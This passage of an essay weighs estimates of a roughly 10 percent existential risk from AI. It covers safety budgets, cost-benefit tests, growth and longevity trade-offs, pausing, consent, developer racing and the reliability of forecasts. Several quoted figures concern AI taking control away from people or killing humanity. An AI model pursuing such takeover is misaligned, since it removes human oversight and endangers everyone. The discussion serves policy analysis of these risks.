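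Dave Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that Jones still favored spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In his August 2025 slides, Jones described a third of that, about $100 billion, as straightforward to justify. Both amounts are much easier to defend at a risk of 10 percent than at 1 percent.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They compared a future with risky AI to one in which AI is certain to be safe but people permanently give up a fixed share of their yearly consumption. Even with a low risk estimate of around 1 percent, they found that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption. They called the present underinvestment "colossal." Their 10 percent is the most the planner would pay for complete safety.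 It supports a particular budget only if money can buy a good part of that safety.

### Doubts about what money can buy

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum raised this problem when they discussed Jones's paper under the title *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (orders of magnitude). One reader, who had seen only a summary, asked what Jones had assumed about "how much AI risk reduction you get per dollar." This reader also worried that spending $100 billion a year could be worse than spending nothing, since many people who try to reduce AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it. Jones's curve excludes this possibility because it assumes that more spending always lowers the risk. If spending can instead raise the risk (a negative elasticity), a higher probability of catastrophe makes careless spending more dangerous as well as good spending more valuable.

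Lashkari doubted that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how quickly companies develop AI or what they build. The cost of a slower rollout may never appear in a safety budget, and a large safety budget may achieve little if development speeds up at the same time. He also pointed out that the United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on climate change, a problem whose trends are more predictable and whose damage is more concrete. That figure gives some idea of what a democracy has been willing to spend, though it doesn't prove that less should be spent on AI risk.

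### A cost-benefit test for governments

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular set of projects is worth its cost. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war, into a risk of at least 17 percent that one of these kills 5 billion people or more. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85 percent for the next one. An average American then has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe during that decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

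They then propose measures that the US government could fund for ten years at a cost of less than $400 billion. They expect these to lower the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit as follows:

- A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
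- With 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the low end of the range used by the Department of Transportation, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If all the benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it by 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The measures therefore pass the test even if benefits to foreigners are not counted, and Shulman and Thornley calculate that about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. They consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the measures' effect. With that figure and less cautious assumptions about the value of life and the discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

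Spending on catastrophic risks need not be proportional to their probabilities. AI is the largest of the three risks, but Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Nuclear measures get a similar sum. Nearly all the rest, about $300 billion, goes to pandemic prevention, because vaccine programs and a national wastewater network are expensive. They also argue that the pandemic measures would be worth funding just for their effect on outbreaks the size of Covid-19. A government could therefore fund most of this plan without believing any estimate of existential risk.

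The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley support it with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge collection of worlds that differ wherever we are uncertain about our own, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in every thousand. This makes the claim clear but provides no evidence for it. They also do not divide the effect among the three risks, so a reader cannot tell whether the last billion for wastewater monitoring does as much good as another billion for AI safety would.

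A project can pass such a test and still be a poor use of some donors' money. A commenter on Jones's paper noted that charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cheap ways to help people in poor countries, save a life for about $5,000. If Shulman and Thornley's measures lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save at least 5 million lives worldwide on average, at a cost of up to $80,000 per life. If they lowered it by 0.5 points, the cost would be up to $16,000 per life. Both costs are low by the standards of US safety rules, but a donor who cares equally about everyone alive today would do better to start with GiveWell's charities. A longtermist would also count the loss of all future generations, which could easily reverse that ranking.

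Shulman and Thornley do not want governments to reason like that longtermist. If the loss is nearly unlimited, even a tiny reduction in risk justifies almost any sacrifice by people alive today, and voters would reject such a policy. They think an ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best projects pass either test and further spending has steeply diminishing returns. If they are right, people who agree on the risk but disagree greatly about the value of the future should still support many of the same next steps.

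Governments sometimes pay to prevent very unlikely disasters. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) examined asteroid defense in *Existential AI risk*, her comment on Jones's paper. An asteroid that might end civilization arrives about once in 700,000 years, and one that could destroy a city about once in 20,000 years. The United States began serious work on deflection in 2015 and changed an asteroid's path in 2022. Chevalier guessed that US spending of about $3 billion, a generous estimate, had halved the danger, which would cut each American's risk by about 0.0012 percentage points over ten years.

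Per dollar, that is nearly three times what Shulman and Thornley's measures would achieve if they reduced risk by 0.1 percentage points, although the asteroid risk is hundreds of times smaller. The comparison overstates the value of asteroid defense, because Chevalier counted a city-destroying asteroid on US soil as if it killed the whole population. It still shows that a tiny risk can be worth spending money on when the technology for reducing it is reliable.

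Chevalier used the asteroid program mainly to question Jones's optimism about what people will pay. The program implies that the government valued an American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the figure Jones would use over the same ten years. She suggested that voters may find small probabilities hard to judge. Countries also benefit from one another's asteroid defense without paying, and they could do the same with AI safety research. Shulman and Thornley see cooperation as the answer, because a $1 trillion project that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

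### The demand for matching budgets

Some advocates want a simpler link between risks and budgets. In an open letter to policymakers, *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Knight Lee compares about $800 billion of annual US military spending with about $0.1 billion for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Lee argues that a government that spends 8,000 times less on alignment "must also believe that AI risk is 8000 times less." By this reasoning, if military threats are equivalent to at most an 8 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills a tenth of humanity, the government must put the equivalent risk from AI at no more than 0.001 percent.

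Lee then argues that nobody can reasonably be so confident. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold after learning more. Someone who sees even a 0.05 percent chance of later agreeing with experts that the risk is 2 percent must already put the risk at at least 0.001 percent, since 0.05 percent of 2 percent is 0.001 percent. This step is sound and useful because it shows how hard it is to justify a tiny estimate when many informed people disagree.

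The first step is much weaker. One reader called it a non sequitur, since the right ratio between two budgets need not match the ratio between two risks. Another wrote that a government only has to believe military spending is 8,000 times more helpful to its goals, which include keeping constituents happy, to justify its budget. Even that may be too strong, because past decisions and political bargains can produce budgets that no single person would have chosen.

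Lee replied that a footnote already covered this point. The letter assumes that spending 10 percent more reduces both risks by a similar percentage. Anyone who accepts that AI risk is high but defends the current ratio of military to alignment spending therefore needs to explain why. They might argue, for example, that 10 percent more military spending lowers military risk by 10 percent, while 10 percent more alignment spending lowers AI risk by only 0.1 percent.

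When money is divided well between two risks, the last dollar spent on each has the same value, so each budget is proportional to elasticity × risk × loss. If the elasticities and losses are equal, budgets should be proportional to risks, as Lee demands. With a 5 percent risk from AI and an 8 percent military risk, the alignment budget would then be $500 billion. If the elasticity for AI were a hundred times lower than for the military, as in Lee's example, the budget would be $5 billion, still fifty times the $0.1 billion in the letter. Justifying $0.1 billion would require an elasticity about 5,000 times lower. These calculations assume that the military budget is about right and that its only purpose is to prevent catastrophe, and many people would reject both assumptions. Lee's principle is false as a general rule, but the challenge to defenders of the present ratio is fair.

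Other readers asked what the money would buy. One wrote that it is clear how to spend money on an army, but that alignment had no concrete plans, and "concrete plans translate into a budget." Lee compared this to a country whose enemies have developed drone swarms that its tanks and ships cannot stop. No expert knows what will work, Lee argued, but the country would be foolish to cut its military budget for that reason. When pressed, Lee suggested better security at AI companies, research grants, public education and a reserve fund to compensate people if governments ever had to shut AI systems down. The drone example is a good reason to pay for exploration, but it does not establish how much to spend. A country with no promising designs should probably fund many small trials before it orders a large fleet.

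Lee also argued that uncertainty cannot reduce the value of spending very much. If there is a 50 percent chance that 10 percent more alignment spending lowers the risk by a tenth, the expected reduction is at least a twentieth. Lee gives no evidence that the chance is that high, and even a 50 percent chance would make alignment research extraordinarily good value. Ten percent of $0.1 billion is $10 million, and a twentieth of a 5 percent risk is a quarter of a percentage point, while Shulman and Thornley hope for at least a tenth of a point from $400 billion.

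### Christiano and Hanson on effort and timing

Paul Christiano, one of the optimists in the 2020 exchange, reasoned much as Jones did, but without the calculus. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he said that the value of working on alignment depends on the fraction of the future's expected value that failure would lose, multiplied by how strongly that fraction responds to effort. He used a loss of 10 percent, which he hoped effort could halve, but admitted that the 10 percent was "kind of a random number." He thought one more person could easily contribute a thousandth of the reduction, or 1 part in 20,000 of the value of the future.

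Christiano later described the effort as a thousand people working full time for twenty years. If each cost $200,000 a year, it would take $4 billion to reduce the risk by 5 percentage points. On Jones's baseline curve, spending a whole year of US GDP would lower a 10 percent risk by only 2.5 points. Christiano's guess therefore implies more than ten thousand times as much risk reduction per dollar. A disagreement over whether the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent seems small by comparison, because it changes the value of the next dollar only tenfold.

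Christiano's hopeful figure depends on how few people worked on alignment, so his argument weakens as the field grows. A person who joins after the first thousand should expect to achieve less than a thousandth of the original reduction, even if the remaining risk is large.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson explained why he wanted only about a hundred people working on the problem for now. Money spent now is not available later, when people will know more about the problem, so he wanted a compelling reason to spend it early. He had not heard one, and he expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late. Someone could accept a 10 percent risk and still agree with him that most of the money should be saved for a time when it would do more good.

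Whether it is better to spend money on research now or save it for later depends on how much time there is. If savings grow by 5 percent a year after inflation, $1 becomes about $2.65 in twenty years. Assuming a dollar of research is as effective then as it is now, waiting is better if there is an even chance that the money arrives in time, because half of $2.65 is more than $1. It is worse if the chance is one in five, because a fifth of $2.65 is about 53 cents. Better knowledge would make later research more effective, but each additional dollar would be less useful as the number of researchers grows.

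AI Impacts' *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* reports that Hanson expected human-level AI to be a century or even several centuries away, and suggests that this explains much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk. That expectation now looks wrong. Researchers also no longer have to wait for a concrete design, since they can study and test highly capable systems. Hanson's own argument now supports having far more than a hundred people working on the problem, even if the estimated risk is still 10 percent.

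## Taking or refusing a 10 percent risk for the sake of benefits

People who create a risk can also decide not to create it. Advanced AI might make everyone far richer and cure many diseases, so refusing to build it would mean giving up the chance of these benefits. Two people who agree on a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and on what prevention could achieve, may still disagree about whether anyone should build the technology.

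### Similar numbers, opposite conclusions

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops advanced AI, has repeatedly given numbers between 10 and 20 percent, though for different events. Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026) reports that he told China Media Group in September 2026 that AI has about a 90 percent chance of turning out well and a 10 percent chance of turning out badly. Earlier that month, TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reported Senator Cruz's recollection that Musk had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 percent. In July, an interviewer from *The Economist* asked Musk whether he still saw a 10 to 20 percent risk of killer robots ending civilization. *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克*, from the Chinese site 新浪网 (Sina, 2026), reports that he did not deny it, and its headline gives his advice as not to press the stop button and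 to enjoy the journey. Because the events differ, the 10 percent figure he gave in September need not mean that he had become more optimistic.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, gives similar numbers but wants much more caution. Fortune reported in 2025 that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI taking control away from people, which need not involve killing anyone. He called this a "wild guess" and regretted having to agree with Musk. *“AI教父”辛顿* (凤凰网 [Phoenix], 2026) reported that when the BBC asked him in September 2026 about AI killing everyone within ten years, he answered that 10 percent did not seem unreasonable and 1 percent would be silly, but that nobody knew how to make a proper estimate. He had also shortened the period in which he thought a catastrophe might happen, from an initial 30 to 50 years to perhaps ten years or less. If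 his estimate of the total risk has stayed about the same, he now believes the risk per year is much higher.

The next month, Hinton explained what he thought a 10 percent risk implies. If you heard that a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus." *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the day the interview appeared, Hinton and about 400 other scientists called for a global organization that would decide how securely developers must contain models capable of hacking, and would keep a record of failures. This is much less restrictive than a ban on building advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, who in 2023 had put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20 percent, also signed.

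In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, which again could mean less than extinction. He has continued to build more powerful models, but in September 2026 he told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, "We need to slow down." His staff disagree about how to respond to the danger. That same month the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company was "trying its best." His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware, in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

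Hinton's comparison is persuasive because a bus ride is worth little and another bus will come. But a patient who will probably die within a year might sensibly choose an operation that has a 10 percent chance of killing them. Whether building AI is more like the bus or the operation depends on how much good it would do, and on whether a safer version will be available later.

### What faster growth is worth

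The economist Charles Jones, whose work on safety budgets came up earlier, tried to calculate how large a risk the benefits could justify. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In one version of the model, which he had set out in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises the growth of consumption per person from 2 to 10 percent a year. The price is a single, immediate chance that everyone dies. A planner who wants the greatest total wellbeing should go ahead if

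(1 − risk) × value of the future with AI > value of the future without AI.

The highest acceptable risk is therefore

1 − (value without AI ÷ value with AI).

The result depends mainly on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption falls as people grow richer. Economists describe this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If it is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. In both of these cases, satisfaction has an upper limit.

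Jones also considered two cases with larger benefits. In one, AI makes people infinitely rich at once. In the other, it also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that the planner should accept.

| What AI brings if all goes well | Risk aversion about 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
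|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

A 10 percent risk is acceptable throughout the first column. In the other two columns, it is acceptable only if AI also lengthens lives.

In Jones's model, even infinite wealth can fail to justify a 10 percent risk. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times an average year's consumption of about $40,000. When risk aversion is 2, his equations imply that no amount of wealth could raise that value above seven times present consumption. Infinite wealth would therefore make life at most one-sixth better, and ordinary economic growth would in time bring much of that improvement anyway. Added up over the future, with later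 years counting for less, life is worth 325 years of present consumption without AI and 350 with infinite wealth. A 90 percent chance of 350 is worth only 315, so the planner should refuse a 10 percent risk.

Jones (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk to business lobbyists and public affairs staff, that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV. People who already live well would gain more from extra years of life than from more possessions, and extinction would take all their remaining years.

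With logarithmic utility, extra wealth doesn't lose its appeal in this way, because the tenth doubling adds as much utility as the first. Jones wondered whether entrepreneurs might not be very risk averse. That would fit Musk's advice to enjoy the journey, but Musk may also expect larger benefits than Hinton does, or believe that nobody can stop the technology.

The talk's figure of 33 percent for logarithmic utility comes from a simpler version of the model, in which society chooses how many years to run the AI. Each year adds 10 percent to consumption and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. At first, life is worth six times consumption, so the yearly risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. As people get richer, their lives become worth more relative to consumption, and society should stop when this ratio reaches ten. With logarithmic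 utility, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the accumulated risk reaches 33 percent. When risk aversion is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having run a 4 percent risk. The total risk would not pass 10 percent until about ten and a half years.

Even planners with logarithmic utility should never take the gamble if the risk of extinction is 2 percent a year, because the first year's expected loss is equivalent to 12 percent of consumption and the gain is only 10 percent.

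Jones told his audience that the acceptable risk falls to "2% or less" for people who are more risk averse. That figure fits a risk aversion of 3, but his paper gives between 4 and 5 percent for a risk aversion of 2. Both figures are below 10 percent, so the difference doesn't matter to someone deciding about a 10 percent risk.

### What longer lives are worth

Medical progress changes the result so much because it offers more years of life, which extinction takes away. In Jones's model, only a person's total risk of death matters, whether the cause is cancer or AI. Additional years of life also do not lose value the way additional possessions do.

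A 10 percent risk could be worth taking even if AI cut the death rate by much less than half. With 10 percent growth and Jones's other assumptions, a cut of about 11 percent would be enough if risk aversion is 2, and about 17 percent if it is 3. Life expectancy would then rise from 100 years to about 112 in the first case and 120 in the second. Two equally cautious people could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a 10 percent risk because one expects AI to bring moderate medical progress and the other expects almost none.

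Jones also notes that the benefits and the danger probably go together, because AI that could transform the economy is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. So a developer who promises cures for most diseases should not assume the risk is as low as it would be for a modest technology. But not every medical benefit requires the most dangerous systems. In his 2025 slides, Jones raised the possibility of concentrating on narrow AI, for example for medical research. If narrow systems could provide most of the cures, only the remaining benefits would count in favor of building the riskier ones.

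### Future generations

Longtermists object that extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Jones counts people who are not yet born, but in his main calculations he gives them less weight the later they live. In those calculations, he also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person faces a 10 percent chance of dying either way. He accepts that many people consider extinction worse than this equivalence implies, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

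Giving later years more weight can lower the acceptable risk or greatly raise it, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. When Jones did this for the case of infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent for a risk aversion of 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent for a risk aversion of 3. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose to about 91 percent for both levels of risk aversion. All later generations would then live longer, and because he kept the birth rate fixed, the population would also grow faster forever.

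He checked the second result with a simpler example, in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans. Twice as many people are then alive at any time, so a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing and does not discount the future should accept a risk of up to 50 percent to double lifespans.

Few longtermists would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction for longer lives, let alone a 91 percent risk. Some would reject the assumption that a larger population is better in itself. I think the more important problem is that Jones compares AI now with no AI ever. If people refuse the gamble in his model, they go on dying at the old rate forever. In reality, they could develop the same technology later or find other ways to live longer.

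### Waiting for a safer version

Jones acknowledges this limitation. He writes that it may be best to delay AI until further work can no longer lower the risk, and to apply calculations like his only then. Tom Houlden explored such pauses in an extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing for some time was best in cases where his original table had suggested otherwise.

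Jones's formulas can also be used to estimate how much people would lose by waiting. Suppose risk aversion is 2, and AI would bring 10 percent growth and halve the death rate but has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone if people build it today. This is an acceptable gamble if the alternative is never having AI. But waiting five years is better if the risk would then be below about 7.6 percent, and waiting ten years is better if it would be below about 5 percent. Each year of delay is roughly as bad as half a percentage point of extinction risk, which makes sense because halving the death rate would have saved half a percent of the population every year.

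The loss from waiting is almost the same when the acceptable risk is 91 percent. A planner who would take a 90 percent risk of extinction rather than live without AI forever should still wait ten years if that reduces a 10 percent risk to 5 percent. Jones's high cutoffs apply to the choice between taking the risk and never having AI, so they are not a reason to hurry.

People who want to move quickly can reply that patients who die during a ten-year pause will not benefit from a cure that arrives afterward, and that the pause may not make AI any safer. This argument is serious if safety research is making little progress, or if less careful developers would use the time to catch up. It is much weaker if a few years of testing would remove several percentage points of risk. Much of the disagreement about pausing is therefore about how quickly the risk would fall, which a single estimate of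 10 percent does not show.

### Who may accept the risk

Coxon's charge of gambling with our lives would have force even if the gamble were a good one, because nobody can opt out of a risk to all of humanity the way a patient can refuse a dangerous operation or a passenger can stay off the bus. Jones's planner chooses for everyone, using a single level of risk aversion.

Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to gamble. With a risk aversion of 2, an average American should accept a risk of up to 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. By the same formula, someone who consumes half as much should accept up to about 14 percent. At a 10 percent risk, the average American should therefore refuse and the poorer person should accept, even though they have the same attitude to risk. If a rich country refused the gamble, it would be deciding for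 poorer people who might have wanted to take it, while a company that took it would impose the risk on everyone who did not want to.

Defenders of AI development can point out that societies often impose risks without asking every person affected. Governments approve power plants and highways that will predictably kill some people, and requiring unanimous consent would stop almost everything. People who die of diseases that AI could have cured have not agreed to a delay either. These are good replies to a demand for unanimous consent, but they do not show that a few companies should decide. Governments that approve a dangerous project usually answer to voters and can set conditions or order compensation, which would be useless after extinction. The companies also have a conflict of interest. As Jones observed, AI labs do not bear all the harm they risk causing, although their owners would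 collect much of the profit.

### When others will build it anyway

A developer can believe that a 10 percent risk is unacceptable and still continue building AI. Suppose a careful company expects its competitors to build dangerous AI whatever it does. If the total risk is 12 percent without the company's safety work and 10 percent with it, the company makes the world safer by continuing. Its managers can choose between 12 and 10 percent, but not zero. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic is trying its best makes sense on this view, even though he considers the danger enormous.

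The argument depends on the risk being 12 percent without the company, which nobody can measure. The company may also push its competitors to move faster, attract more investment to the field, or make discoveries that competitors copy. If the risk without the company would be 9 percent, its participation increases the risk. Its managers and employees have strong financial reasons to believe the 12 percent estimate, and I would want outside evidence before accepting it.

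Even if each company is right that stopping alone would achieve little, they may all be better off stopping together. In his interview, Shah similarly described racing as a bad trade for everyone involved. Competition is therefore a reason to seek agreements and regulation rather than oppose them. Amodei can build AI and say that "we" need to slow down without contradicting himself, as long as he supports measures that would also bind his own company. Jones suggested taxing AI chips and using the revenue to subsidize safety. Hinton expects governments to cooperate eventually, because none of them wants AI to replace humanity, but he doubts that they will act in time.

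Competition also makes it hard to infer people's values from what they do. Someone who builds AI despite a 10 percent risk may think the benefits are worth it, or may hate the gamble but see no way to prevent it. Someone with the second view would welcome a reliable international pause that someone with the first would oppose.

### Values or wording

People who disagree publicly about AI seem to differ more in their predictions than in their values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI risk. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction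 unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

The guests did not agree on an estimate of the risk, so the study cannot show why people who agree on 10 percent reach different conclusions. It may also miss some disagreements about values, because speakers often left their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues had to infer about 42 percent of the value judgments in the arguments, compared with 5 percent of the forecasts.

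Musk's 90 percent chance of a good outcome and Hinton's bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing describe the same odds. If a listener expects the same benefits both times but would build AI after hearing Musk and refuse after hearing Hinton, they are responding to the wording. People can guard against this by deciding in advance the highest risk of extinction they would accept for a given benefit, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called the "Faust parameter." Someone whose limit is 5 percent should refuse a 10 percent risk however it is described, and someone whose limit is 30 percent should accept it. If the two have the same benefits and alternatives in mind, they disagree about values, and rewording the risk would not resolve their disagreement.

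## How much a poorly grounded 10 percent should count

An estimate is robust if we should expect it to change little with more evidence or thinking. Shah thought his 10 percent estimate was not robust.

Suppose a hospital has performed an operation 10,000 times and 1,000 of the patients have died, so it puts the risk at 10 percent. Surgeons at another hospital are about to introduce a new operation and also put the risk at 10 percent, but they give this guess only as much weight as one death in ten operations. Each hospital then operates on 100 patients, 20 of whom die. The first hospital's estimate rises to 10.1 percent (1,020 ÷ 10,100), and the second's rises to 19 percent (21 ÷ 110).

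An estimate that isn't robust may be too low as well as too high. If the surgeons had expected to lower theirs later, they should have lowered it already. Shah's own estimate later went up.

Risk scientists call the evidence behind an estimate its "strength of knowledge". According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), strength of knowledge helps decision-makers judge whether to gather more data, but it does not measure the quality of the assessment. People can study a question carefully and still know little about it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is not even a standard method for calculating existential risk from AI.

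### The case against using the number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They accept that a 10 percent risk of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, but they deny that anyone has good grounds for this number or any other. They write that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence.

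Past experience is one kind of evidence for a probability. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no good reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but we can't learn from any of them whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

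A reliable theory can make up for missing experience. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would ruin harvests around the world. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

That leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think skill at ordinary forecasts is weak evidence that someone can forecast AI risk, just as a good record with elections would not make someone's prediction of an alien landing credible. Forecasters also disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

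Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record cannot show whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to establish that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

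An easier test, however, is to collect 2,000 events to which the second forecaster gave 1 percent and count how many happened. If their true chances averaged half a percent, about 10 would have happened instead of 20. For someone who never goes below 10 percent, 200 events would be enough. The argument is therefore strong when people disagree about whether a risk is 1 percent or one in a million, but much weaker against a forecaster who says 10 percent. Even so, skill at forecasting ordinary events may not carry over to AI.

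Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is that political legitimacy requires a government to justify restrictions on people's freedom to them, and that a guess isn't enough. For this reason they discuss only why forecasters might overestimate the risk, for example because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it. But forecasters can also err in the other direction. The tournament's participants badly underestimated the speed of AI progress.

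### Replies to the skeptics

Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that make sense for a range of possible risks and would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably increase the danger. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. The reader did not claim that this made restrictions right.

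Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a repeat of the tournament might produce different numbers. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, sees this as an advantage, because estimates should change with the news. Users of Metaculus, the forecasting website where Hickman worked, gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34 percent chance in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. The early estimates were useful even though they changed, but there is much clearer evidence of a war that is days away than of human extinction from AI.

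Hickman also suggests checking people's estimates against how they would revise them after possible events. In one example, a person puts the risk from AI at about one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand after a hugely disruptive cyberattack that used AI. The person sees a 1 percent chance of such an attack. By the averaging rule in Lee's letter, the present estimate should therefore be at least 1 percent of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, so the numbers are inconsistent. People can find mistakes in some guesses this way without waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens.

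The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, and wanted AI development to go ahead.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) used the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, he argued, our ignorance would not be reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do would not reduce the chance that they kill us to 1 percent, because the possibilities need not be equally likely. He also showed that the choice of reference class can easily determine the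 estimate. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, more intelligent species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times and wiped them out every time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.

Alexander is right to criticize anyone who infers safety from ignorance. His own rule, that a statement we are totally uncertain about should get a probability of 50 percent, is less convincing. Someone who knows nothing about whether AI will kill everyone, enslave everyone or do neither could just as well give each outcome a probability of one third. He did not use the rule for AI, though. He reached his estimate of 33 percent by thinking about the question, and he conceded that things may well turn out fine.

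Cowen does support work on alignment and has funded some of it. The charge of fallacy does not defeat his best argument, which is that the stable world Americans are used to is ending anyway, so refusing AI would replace one uncertain future with another. Someone could accept this and still prefer slower development, but Cowen saw no prospect of international cooperation and did not want China to take the lead.

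Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object to using these particular probabilities in policy, but allow that better evidence could change this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they also note that attackers do not have to wait for organizations' slow adoption of AI. Their case about deliberate misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

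The two sides agree most about research. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and that opponents of regulation made such demands over tobacco and fossil fuels. They want regulators to begin by making it easier to identify and study the dangers of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), likewise make reducing uncertainty "a first-rate policy goal". *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 percent chance of building, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and some precautions.

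### Ellsberg's urns

Many people dislike a gamble more when they do not know the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when a red ball wins a prize, and most still prefer it when a black ball wins. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify both choices, because the urn would have to contain fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones.

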